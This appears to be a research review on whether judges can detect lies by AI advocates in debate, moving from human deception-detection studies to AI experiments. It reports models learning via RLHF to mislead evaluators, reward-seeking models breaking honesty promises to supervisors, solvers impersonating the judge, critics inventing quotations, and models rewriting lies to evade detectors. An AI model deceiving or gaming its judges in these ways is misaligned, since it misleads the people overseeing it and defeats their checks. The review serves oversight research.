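Instructions can also change how suspicious AI judges are. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four language models the principles of seven theories of deception and collected 39,200 verdicts on 700 statements. Depending on the theory, the models judged between 32% and 88% of the statements true, while accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%. Markowitz and Levine conclude that the theories gave the models a rule for deciding when they lacked good evidence, but did little to help them tell lies from truths.

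But the accuracy figures may hide a difference in sensitivity. About 59% of the 700 statements were true, so a program that always answered "truth" would have beaten the models under every theory. With truth-default theory, the models were right 58% of the time, but they accepted 89% of truths and 87% of lies, which gives a sensitivity (d′) below 0.1. With the "verifiability approach", which relies on details that somebody could check, they were right only 55% of the time but had a d′ of about 0.5. These d′ values are rough because they pool five very different sets of statements, but they suggest that telling a judge what to look for might help more than telling the judge to be suspicious.

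A warning about a particular statement may not persuade people. Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people statements along with verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector, which was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others. People followed the accurate detector more, but they departed furthest from its verdict when it was confident, especially when it confidently said "lie". Their adjustments either made the detector's verdicts worse or failed to improve them. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrated their own ability, started from a presumption of honesty, and were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying, though a judge in a debate has to accuse someone.

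### Two speakers who contradict each other

In a debate, the judge can't believe both advocates because they contradict each other, so truth bias cannot decide the verdict. The base-rate problem also disappears when exactly one of the two answers is right, because half of the advocates are then defending a wrong answer, however rarely the system would lie on its own. In consultancy, the judge hears only one advocate and can still give it the benefit of the doubt.

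The judge's low sensitivity remains, however, and the formula for comparing a lie with a truth shows how much it matters. Suppose that speakers' impressions of dishonesty follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average is higher by d′ for liars. The difference between two debaters' impressions then has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, so a judge who rejects the one who seems less honest is right with probability

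Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.20/1.41) = Φ(0.14) ≈ 0.56

To be right nine times in ten, the judge would need a d′ of about 1.8, nine times as high.

The calculation assumes that exactly one debater is lying, that the judge's impressions of liars vary as much as impressions of honest speakers, and that the two impressions are independent. It also assumes that the judge has no prior preference for either answer, and that lies by AI debaters are as hard to detect as lies by human strangers. It leaves out anything the judge learns from the debaters' replies to each other.

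If both debaters are copies of the same model, how honest one seems is probably not independent of how honest the other seems. Human speakers differ greatly in how honest they seem, which makes comparisons between them unreliable. Two copies would share much of their manner, so comparing them would cancel some of that variation. If half the variation came from their shared manner, accuracy would rise to 58%, which is still a small gain.

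A prior preference for one answer matters more. Suppose the judge's prior opinion favours one answer by one standard deviation of these impressions. The judge would be right 80% of the time when the favoured answer was correct and only 29% of the time when it was wrong. If the two cases were equally common, overall accuracy would be 54%, but this average would not show how badly the judge does when their first opinion is mistaken. Prior opinion has the same kind of effect here as truth bias has on judgments of single statements.

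Truth bias can also influence the outcome through individual claims. A debater may make many claims for an answer, and an opponent with limited space may dispute only a few. Levine's theory suggests that the judge will accept most of the others without considering whether they are true. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026), which applies the theory to people's dealings with AI, opens with a similar failure, in which students used references that an AI system had made up.

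Telling the judge to be suspicious of every claim would bring back the problem of rare lies, because a dishonest advocate can build a misleading case mostly out of true statements. If one claim in 20 were false, a judge as accurate as Bond and DePaulo's would be right about only 6% of the claims they marked as false. An opponent who knows which claim is false can direct the judge's suspicion to it, if the judge can tell a justified objection from an invented one.

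## Training people to spot lies, and teaching them to question

Courses in lie detection make people slightly more accurate, partly by helping them recognise lies and partly by making them more suspicious. Some methods of questioning have produced larger gains in accuracy. These methods are meant to make lies easier to recognise, and those most relevant to an AI advocate do so by comparing what the speaker says with facts.

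### Courses in the signs of lying

A 2012 meta-analysis by Driskell pooled 16 published studies of lie-detection training, with 2,847 trainees, and found that trained people were more accurate than untrained people by 0.50 standard deviations. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 studies, eight of them unpublished, and found a smaller gain of 0.33 standard deviations. At that size, the average trained person is more accurate than about 63% of untrained people.

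Hauch and colleagues thought Driskell's figure was too high, partly because Driskell had compared several trained groups with the same untrained group and counted each comparison separately. But when Driskell used only one result per study, the gain was 0.54. The choice of studies probably matters more. Hauch and colleagues found 13 relevant studies that Driskell had not included, with an average gain of only 0.08. Published studies also showed larger gains than unpublished ones (0.37 against 0.20), so even 0.33 may be somewhat too high.

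Courses about what speakers say produced a gain of 0.65. They taught people to look for features such as plentiful detail, a logical structure, reported conversations and admissions of forgetting. Courses about body language and tone of voice produced a gain of 0.28, and just telling people after each verdict whether they were right produced 0.19. These results fit the evidence that most signs of lying are weak and that the number of details is one of the better ones. Courses of 20 minutes or less had no effect on average.

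Results varied widely between studies, from a loss of 0.67 to a gain of 1.42. Two studies of the Reid Technique, a method that a private company teaches to American police, had opposite results. Training made people less accurate in the study that used interviews about a mock crime, but greatly improved accuracy in the one that used interviews with suspects in real thefts. An organisation buying such a course for its judges could not predict from these results whether it would help.

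### Better judgement or more suspicion

Only 11 of the 30 studies reported accuracy on lies and truths separately. In those, training improved accuracy on lies by 0.42 standard deviations and accuracy on truths by 0.06. Courses that taught signs of truthfulness improved accuracy on truths by 0.78. People may have found more of whatever the course told them to look for. In a 2009 experiment by Masip and colleagues, the signs were useless, but people taught them as signs of lying gave more "lie" verdicts, and people taught them as signs of truth gave more "truth" verdicts.

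Hauch and colleagues could not test for this directly, because most studies did not report how often judges said "lie". But Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, gives pooled figures from earlier research that make a rough calculation possible. Training raised accuracy on lies from 49% to 55% and lowered accuracy on truths from 58% to 56%. In terms of sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), that gives:

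| | Lies judged to be lies | Truths judged to be lies | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Trained | 55% | 44% | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Levine takes these figures to mean that training mainly makes people cynical. That is largely right, since the judges' tendency to believe almost disappeared. But if that had been the only change, the trained judges would have recognised about 53% of lies and 54% of truths. They did about two percentage points better on both, so they also became slightly better at telling lies from truths.

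Only that small improvement would help in a debate. By the formula for comparing one lie with one truth, raising d′ from 0.18 to 0.28 would increase a judge's accuracy from 55% to 58%.

### Training in signs that don't work

Training may make people listen more carefully, whatever it teaches them. To control for this, Levine and colleagues (2005) gave one group bogus training. That group learned four cues that earlier research had found to be unrelated to lying, a second group learned four cues that research had linked to lying, and a third received no training.

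In the first experiment, the group with bogus training was the most accurate and the group with genuine training was the least accurate. The researchers examined the recordings and found that three of the four "genuine" cues pointed the wrong way. The two speakers showed those cues more when they were honest, or less when they lied, than the research would predict. The speakers also differed from each other far more than either speaker's lies differed from their truths. The advantage of bogus training did not reappear in a second experiment.

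In the final experiment, the researchers taught people the cues that did distinguish lies from truths in those particular recordings. Untrained people were right 50% of the time, people with bogus training 56% and people with genuine training 58%, so most of the eight-point gain came from being trained at all. The test was also unrealistically favourable, because the researchers had to know which statements were lies before they could choose which cues to teach. Both kinds of training made people much more likely to say "lie".

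Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues, in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, tested a popular program that teaches people to recognise micro-expressions, very brief facial expressions that supposedly reveal hidden emotions. They assigned 90 people to the program, to bogus training or to no training, and each person judged five videos. Those who had used the program did no better than the others.

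An experiment that trains people to judge AI debates would need a similar control. If researchers compared trained judges only with untrained ones, they could mistake a gain from extra attention for an effect of the lessons. They should also report d′, to distinguish better judgement from greater suspicion.

### One cue instead of many

If most cues are weak, teaching judges a long list of them may do more harm than good. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) instead told people to judge a statement only by how detailed it was, counting detailed statements as true and sparse ones as false.

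In two of their nine studies, people read accounts of how students had spent the previous 15 minutes on campus. Half the students had in fact just stolen an exam paper as part of an experiment. People who judged honesty however they liked were right 50–52% of the time, while verdicts based only on ratings of detail were right 65–67% of the time. The researchers set the cut-off between "lie" and "truth" with data from one study and tested it on the other, to avoid fitting the cut-off to the data used to test it.

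The rule also worked on interviews in German, and about as well when people knew the purpose was to catch liars. But the choice of cue mattered, as people who rated how much speakers averted their gaze could barely separate lies from truths.

The best result came from live interviews. Four interviewers questioned 44 people, scored each account for detail from 0 to 10, and believed anyone who scored at least 6. They were right about 91% of the honest people and 67% of the liars. That is a d′ of about 1.8, which would be enough to pick the honest speaker from a pair nine times in ten. But the result comes from only 44 verdicts about one kind of lie, and accuracy was as low as 59% in other studies in the series.

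An independent replication with 549 people supports part of this. In *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025) again compared judging one cue with judging four. People who rated detail and then applied a fixed cut-off were right 67% of the time, compared with 64% for those who used four cues, including detail. Those who rated detail and then decided for themselves were right 62% of the time, so the advantage of using one cue disappeared without the cut-off. The replication therefore casts doubt on how much people gain by ignoring the other three cues, but it did not test whether paying attention to detail beats unaided judgement.

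The best further evidence on that question comes from Lob, Chakir and colleagues (2024), a team that included Verschuere. *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* reports three studies in which people who followed the rule were more accurate than people who judged freely. In the first, accuracy was 61% with the rule and 53% without it. The researchers then picked videos in which honest speakers looked away and liars held the interviewer's gaze. In one study this removed nearly all the rule's advantage. In another, accuracy with the rule fell from 79% to 68%, although people without it were right only 39% of the time. Even judges who were clearly told to ignore a misleading impression could not fully do so. All three studies used statements from the same mock theft, and each judge assessed only 8 or 12 of them.

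### When detail costs nothing

True accounts should be more detailed than false ones for two main reasons. Someone who lived through an event can draw on memory, while a liar has to invent. A liar may also hold back details for fear that one of them will turn out to be false. An AI advocate defending an answer about a text or a scientific question is not recalling an experience, and it can invent a paragraph of detail as easily as a sentence. It has a similar reason to hold back details only if somebody checks them and it loses when they are false.

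Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025), in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*, tested the rule against lies that an AI model had rewritten. They used 505 stories about personal events, about half of them invented. People rated the true stories as more detailed than the original invented ones by 0.30 standard deviations, a much smaller gap than in the campus studies. The gap vanished (−0.04) after a language model rewrote the invented stories to fool readers who look for detail. When the model rewrote them to fool a computer program instead, people still rated the true stories as more detailed, by 0.36.

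A model can weaken the rule without being told about it. In an earlier experiment, the researchers told a model only to make the invented stories appear truthful to people, without mentioning detail. The gap shrank to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. The rule kept working only when the rewriting was aimed at the computer program. Neither model needed special training, and the newer one, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. In debate, training rewards a system for persuading judges, so a system could learn what its judges look for without anyone telling it. A published rule of thumb that every judge applied in the same way would be an easy target for judge hacking. The experiment used short personal stories that no opponent challenged, but there is no obvious reason why detail would be a better sign of truth in a technical argument, since a wrong answer about medicine can include as many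 dosages, dates and names as a right one.

### Questions instead of signs

Training can also change how people question a speaker. Hartwig and Bond concluded that increasing the differences between liars and honest people should help more than teaching judges to read the existing differences. An interviewer can try to increase the differences by choosing what to ask.

A test at international airports suggests that teaching people to question can make a large difference. Ormerod and Dando (2014) gave security staff two weeks of training, either in spotting suspicious behaviour or in questioning passengers about their stories. Researchers then sent mock passengers with false stories through security. According to Levine, staff who looked for suspicious behaviour caught 3% of them, and staff who asked questions caught about two-thirds. These figures do not show how many honest travellers the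 staff suspected, but greater suspicion alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference, since both groups were looking for liars.

Accuracy has also risen after shorter courses. *Teaching professionals to detect deception* (2012) describes a two-and-a-half-hour workshop on interviewing and on analysing what people say, given to 99 staff at a secure forensic hospital. Their accuracy in judging written transcripts rose from 61% to 70%. Some of that rise may have come from practice or extra effort, which a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out. Because the staff judged transcripts, the test also did not measure how well they could question someone themselves.

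### Letting the speaker commit first

Strategic use of evidence is a method of interviewing suspects when the interviewer already has some evidence. The psychologist Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested a course in it in 2006. Suppose that a wallet has disappeared from a briefcase in a shop, and the police have found a suspect's fingerprints on the briefcase. The interview would go roughly like this:

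1. Before the interview, the interviewer thinks of innocent explanations for the fingerprints. The suspect might have moved the briefcase to reach a shelf.
2. The interviewer asks the suspect to describe the visit to the shop, without mentioning the fingerprints.
3. The interviewer asks questions that give the suspect a chance to offer an innocent explanation, such as whether they noticed a briefcase or touched anything near it.
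4. The interviewer reveals the fingerprints and asks the suspect to explain them.

An innocent person who moved the briefcase has little reason to hide it, and will often mention it by step 3. A thief tends to avoid the subject or deny having touched the briefcase, and that denial contradicts the evidence. By step 4, the thief would have to change their story to claim they had moved the briefcase. If the interviewer had begun with the fingerprints, the thief could have made that claim and sounded like an innocent person.

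In Hartwig's experiment, 82 police trainees each interviewed one mock suspect, who was either guilty or innocent. Trainees who had taken the course were right 85% of the time, compared with 56% for the others. This gain is far larger than the gains from courses that teach cues to lying. Liars also contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, which helps explain the result. However, each percentage is based on only about 41 verdicts. In a 2016 experiment by Luke and colleagues with 59 American officers, accuracy was lower, at 65% with training and 43% without, but the gap was still over 20 points. A 2014 meta-analysis by Hartwig, Granhag and Luke also found that the method widened the gap between how much liars and honest people contradicted the evidence.

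The method can make honest people look like liars, and it can miss real lies. Innocent people may forget touching a briefcase, and their honest mistake will then look like a lie. A guilty suspect who guesses that the police have fingerprints can volunteer the innocent explanation in step 2. The method works best when the speaker does not know what the interviewer knows.

That condition is hard to meet in most experiments on debate, where the AI systems have more information than the judge. A consultant that has read the whole text can work out which passages might contradict it and shape its case to account for them, while the judge has no hidden evidence to reveal in step 4. An opponent with access to the same text could supply that evidence. The judge could also create some uncertainty by looking up a few facts after the advocate has committed to its account, without revealing in advance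 which ones.

Getting the advocate to commit to specific claims is easier. The judge can ask it to state exactly what would be true if its answer were right, then check that statement against later evidence, since the transcript preserves everything the advocate has said.

### Counting what somebody could check

When the interviewer has no evidence, the speaker may still provide a way to find some. This is the idea behind the verifiability approach, which Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher introduced in 2014. A liar wants to give details to sound convincing, but a detail that an investigator could check might expose the lie. The approach therefore predicts that liars will give details that nobody can check.

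An analyst reads the statement and counts the details that an investigator could check. These include activities done with a named person, activities that a named person witnessed, and activities that a camera, bank card, phone or computer would have recorded. For example, the analyst would count "I bought a coffee by card at the library café" but not "I sat on a bench and thought about my essay". A statement with few checkable details is more likely to be false.

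In the first experiment, 38 people wrote truthful or false accounts of what they had done over half an hour. Liars gave fewer checkable details than truth-tellers, but about as many uncheckable ones. In a later version, interviewers told people that the investigator might check what they said. This warning helps because honest people can respond with more checkable details, which is risky for liars. A 2021 meta-analysis by Palena and colleagues found that honest people give more checkable details overall, and that the difference is larger after such a warning.

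Untrained people can apply a simple version of the approach. In the campus studies by Verschuere and colleagues, the honest accounts averaged 8.3 checkable details and the false ones 3.5. When people rated only how checkable each account was, the resulting verdicts were right 69–70% of the time. This was slightly more accurate than using ratings of overall detail, and more accurate than having trained coders count checkable details word by word.

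However, nobody in these studies checked the details. The approach relies on liars fearing that someone will, so a liar without that fear has a simple way to look honest. An AI advocate could name a witness, a page number or a scientific article that does not exist, and a judge who only counted the details would give it credit for each one. To be useful against an AI advocate, the approach also needs somebody to check at least some of the details, and a false one must count heavily against the advocate.

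With that step, the judge would no longer depend on how a liar behaves. An advocate that invented a source would lose when the judge looked for it, and one that avoided checkable claims would have little to support its answer. Some software automates this kind of check for quotations, though a genuine quotation can still mislead.

### The dispute over mental load

Vrij and colleagues have also argued that interviewers should make lying more difficult. They say lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent a story, keep it consistent and watch whether the listener believes it. An extra demand, such as telling the story in reverse order, should therefore be harder for liars. The wider "cognitive approach" also includes encouraging people to say more and asking questions they could not have prepared for, such as where everyone sat during an alleged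 dinner.

In a 2017 meta-analysis, Vrij, Fisher and Blank reported 71% accuracy with the cognitive approach and 56% with standard interviews. Levine, Blair and Carpenter re-examined the analysis in 2018 and disputed that its data supported such an advantage.

Levine also objects to the reasoning behind the approach, which assumes that lying causes a mental state, that this state produces visible signs, and that an interviewer can detect the lie from those signs. Levine points out that theories about fear or guilt have the same structure, and that meta-analyses have found little support for the signs they predict. Supporters can also explain away a failure by saying that the interviewer did not impose enough load, which makes the theory hard to refute unless they specify in advance how much is enough.

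Levine argues that supportive experiments prove little by themselves. In 136 of the 144 results that Hartwig and Bond collected in 2014, a combination of cues correlated at least moderately with lying (.20 or more). But the useful cues changed from one experiment to the next, so a difference that one study finds under mental load may not reappear in another.

A later meta-analysis, which Verschuere and colleagues cite, found the cognitive approach to be 60% accurate, or 55% after correcting for the tendency to publish only successful experiments. Such corrections are uncertain, but Levine has the stronger case on these figures. If 55% is about right, interviewers who make the extra effort do only about as well as unaided judges.

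The outcome matters less for AI advocates, because methods that impose cognitive load would probably not work on them even if Vrij were right about people. A language model can write a story in reverse order without getting tired or nervous. It may make mistakes on a hard task, but there is no obvious reason for it to make more when its answer is false, unless the false answer is harder to defend.

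### What remains without human limits

The methods differ in how much they depend on a liar's limited memory and effort, and how much on facts that somebody can check.

| Method | Human limits it depends on | Checkable facts it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by amount of detail | Inventing detail is harder than remembering it | None, unless liars fear a check |
| Reverse order and other added load | Lying leaves less attention to spare | None |
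| Unexpected questions | Liars cannot prepare every answer | A record, or another person's answer, to compare |
| Strategic use of evidence | Liars do not know what the interviewer knows, and often choose to deny too much | Evidence that the speaker has not seen |
| Counting checkable details | Liars avoid details that might expose them | None to count them, but a real source to confirm them |

Like a person being interviewed, an AI advocate may not know what its questioner knows, however intelligent it is. If the judge or the opponent has a document that the advocate has not seen, the advocate may make a claim that the document contradicts. A more capable advocate would be better at guessing what the document contains and keeping its claims vague, but it still could not be certain. The judge can respond to vague claims by asking for a specific answer and treating a refusal as a weakness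 in the case.

Unexpected questions can expose contradictions as well as poor preparation. Two people lying about having had dinner together may disagree about where they sat, and an AI system may give incompatible answers when a judge asks about the same claim in different ways. The judge can then investigate the contradiction, though it might come from an ordinary error rather than a lie.

These methods work better for events than for arguments. A visit to a shop leaves fingerprints, receipts and witnesses. There may be no comparable evidence for a claim that a proof is valid or a medical treatment is wise, and an advocate can defend such a claim without stating any false facts. The judge can then use these methods only on the parts of the argument that somebody can check, such as a calculation, a quotation or the reported result of a trial.

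## What signs of lying an AI advocate leaves

An AI advocate shows few of the signs found in human liars, and training can remove the ones a judge notices. Other signs may remain where the judge doesn't normally look, such as the model's private reasoning or internal activity, and researchers have built software to search for them.

### Which human cues can appear in a model's text

Researchers who look for lies in written text rely on cues drawn from theories about people. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) lists several of these theories, including cognitive load and reality monitoring, which predicts that memories of real events contain more sights, sounds and places than invented ones. A language model hasn't lived through the events it describes, so we can't assume that these cues apply to its writing.

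Nervousness shows mainly in the voice, face and hands, which a transcript leaves out, though it can also show in the wording. Models write tentative phrases, and may write more of them when they are unsure. But an honest advocate may also be unsure about a hard question, and a dishonest one can easily leave such phrases out.

Hesitation can show a human liar's effort, but it is hard to interpret in a model. A model's delay depends on how busy the computers are and how much text it generates, including any hidden reasoning before the visible answer. Defending a false answer might require longer hidden reasoning, but so might defending a difficult true one. The judge also usually sees only the finished text.

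Thin detail is an even worse guide, since a model can invent detail freely. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's ordinary style may already look honest. The researchers trained a program to tell true accounts of personal events from invented ones, which it did with 78% accuracy. They then chose accounts the program classified correctly and confidently, and asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to reword them so that the program would classify them the other way. The people and the model each had up to ten attempts and saw the program's score after every one.

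The model made 90.6% of the invented accounts pass as true, while people managed this with 52.7%. When the task was to make true accounts look invented, people succeeded 52.2% of the time and the model only 4.2%. Pfründer and colleagues conclude that people changed specific cues to lying, whereas the model made general changes that signal truth, whatever it was asked to do. People had written the lies and a program judged them, so the experiment doesn't show how a human judge would react to a model's own lies. It does suggest that a detector trained on human lies would classify as true almost anything a model had reworded.

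Of the signs of lying in humans, memory slips come closest to applying to an AI advocate. A model can fake an honest speaker's "I don't remember" in any story, but it can also really contradict itself, for example by denying in its third turn what it wrote in its first. A false answer conflicts with some of the evidence, so its defender has more to reconcile. Self-contradiction therefore doesn't depend on fear or experience. But honest advocates make mistakes too, and a model can learn to contradict itself less.

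### Why training should hide the lies that judges catch

According to the selection argument, rewarding a system for being believed will remove the lies its judge can spot and leave the ones the judge can't. This only requires training to make successful arguments more common, so the system doesn't have to plan any deception.

Suppose an advocate defends wrong answers with two kinds of argument. The judge catches 80% of the crude ones and 40% of the subtle ones, so crude arguments succeed 20% of the time and subtle ones 60%. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies each kind in proportion to its success. The odds of a subtle argument then triple every round:

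odds after n rounds = starting odds × (0.60 / 0.20)ⁿ

If one argument in ten is subtle at the start, the odds are 1 to 9, and training has this effect:

| Rounds of training | Subtle arguments | Wrong answers the judge catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 76% |
| 1 | 25% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 50% |
| 4 | 90% | 44% |

After training, the judge spots each kind of argument as well as before but catches far fewer wrong answers. A test of the judge before training would therefore overestimate how well the judge does afterwards.

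The calculation leaves out the option of giving the right answer. If the judge accepts 90% of honest arguments and 60% of subtle lies, the odds of honest arguments relative to subtle lies rise by half each round (0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5), and training favours honesty. The original case for debate depends on this. But a system can't give the right answer if the experimenter has assigned it the wrong one, or if it has no way to work out which answer is right.

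The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes. An opponent that trains alongside the advocate could learn to expose subtle flaws, which would lower the 60% success rate of those flaws. Training also acts directly only on things that affect the reward, so it would not directly remove a sign the judge never sees, such as a pattern in the model's internal activity.

### Training on human approval

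*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported an early test of the argument with human evaluators. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings. Rating every output would be too expensive, so developers usually train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

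Wen and colleagues trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Nobody told either model to mislead. For the reading questions, the researchers tried one reward based on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and another based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests of each problem, because their human evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program.

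| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved of the model's outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often after it was trained, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. They used all their time on the reading questions, and they worked slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they had not become careless.

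Training changed the text as expected from the selection argument. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its errors easy to catch. After training, its wrong arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. The programming model's faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

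Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether their outputs were correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The models date from 2023, had about seven billion parameters and faced no opponent, so the error rates are weak evidence about a current debater. The experiment also doesn't show that the models were lying, since they may not have internally represented their answers as wrong, but the result is equally bad for a judge who needs the right answer.

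### Learning what the grader wants

A model could also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and providing it, which researchers call reward-seeking. This habit is hard to observe because it produces the same behavior as trying to do the job properly whenever the grader rewards good work.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Their method worked like this:

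1. They wrote two sets of false documents. In one, the automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a task in which the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to its supervisor and breaking it to finish.
4. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise.

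A copy of a late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the grader's description grew from 16 percentage points to 78 between the two versions.

The researchers used documents because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one such case, a model chose the users' side, reasoning that graders would reward it. The researchers also ran tests about harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, but their choices changed little when the grader wasn't one of the parties.

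These were experimental versions of an older model, with beliefs the researchers had implanted. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and none of the tasks was a debate. But a reward-seeking debater could use anything it had learned about how judges decide, including their published instructions, so it wouldn't have to discover a judge's weaknesses by trial and error.

### Debaters trained against an AI judge

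In the most direct tests, researchers train debaters on a judge's verdicts. They use an AI judge because training needs far more verdicts than people could give. Two groups reported such experiments in 2026, with different results.

Wells and colleagues trained one AI system to solve mathematics problems and another to criticise the solutions in front of a weaker AI judge. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, which made the judge less reliable.

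Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate made this kind of exploitation less of a problem. The general term for it is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge replaces the human raters. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in a US mathematics competition. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout, and the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

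In the version without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy improved and then fell. The solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

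The debate version added a critic, which received whatever share of the judge's eight votes the solver failed to win. The judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before for much longer, and the solver didn't develop the habit of impersonation. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without the critic. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

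(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

It matters more that accuracy did not collapse than that it rose by two points, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did so clumsily and sometimes revealed the instruction, writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Such slips are a clear sign of lying. They disappeared with training because the solver began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly, not because it learned to lie better. Solving them correctly was apparently an easier way to win. The solver made this change even without a critic, though in that case it went on to exploit the judge.

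The critic had no such option when the solution was right, because it received more reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

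The researchers attribute the contrast with Wells and colleagues' results partly to problem difficulty. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training, and its reasoning length was limited. That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it in isolation. Together, the experiments suggest that an opponent can make honesty advantageous for a system that chooses its answer, while a system that must always attack or defend one position still learns to exploit the judge's errors. Neither experiment tested whether the same tricks would fool people.

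### Arguing against a belief

Honest debaters have an advantage even before an opponent replies if a model is less persuasive when it argues for a claim it believes is false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using questions without an agreed answer, such as moral dilemmas. They asked four models each question five times, reworded it, and kept only the 145 questions on which every model's view stayed the same after the rewording. The models then argued both for and against their own views before an AI judge.

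All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when a different AI model compared pairs of arguments by the same debater, it rated the arguments against the debater's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. A polished argument was therefore, if anything, a sign that the model did not believe it.

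Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may produce more elaborate arguments because it takes more effort, but they doubt that this explanation from human psychology applies to models. A simpler possibility is that a position most people reject needs more explanation.

The greater persuasiveness of debaters arguing for their own beliefs is also uncertain evidence that a judge can detect honesty. The judge picked the same side of a question in about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing. Models trained on similar text may often share opinions, so a debater arguing for its own belief may also have been arguing for the judge's, which alone could have made it more persuasive.

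When the models could choose which side to argue, they often switched to the judge's side if they had read a description of a judge who would probably disagree with them. Without such a description, they rarely abandoned their own view. An advocate that picks its answer this way provides no independent check on the judge's opinion.

### Looking for lies inside the model

Software may be able to find signs of lying outside the visible text, even when the text itself shows none. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from AISI, compared four detectors that use three kinds of evidence.

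The first kind of sign is written reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI model reads these steps along with the answer and rates how likely the first model is to have lied, from 0 to 10. In this study, a score of 8 or more counted as a lie.

A second detector uses output probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so software can measure how strongly it favours "yes" over "no". The detector asks 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie and combines the results:

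score = b + w₁[log p₁(yes) − log p₁(no)] + … + w₅₀[log p₅₀(yes) − log p₅₀(no)]

The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples of lies and honest answers. The idea is that a model that has just lied may answer other questions a little differently.

The remaining two detectors are probes, which use the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small program that learns which patterns in these numbers go with lying. In the simplest case, it multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. The "Apollo" probe, based on earlier work at Apollo Research, uses the activations from when the model gives its answer. The "Did-You-Lie" probe uses the activations at the word "yes" or "no" after the model is asked whether it lied.

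To test a lie detector, researchers need to know that a model believes one thing and says another. A model trained to believe that the sky is green isn't lying when it says so. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven earlier families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

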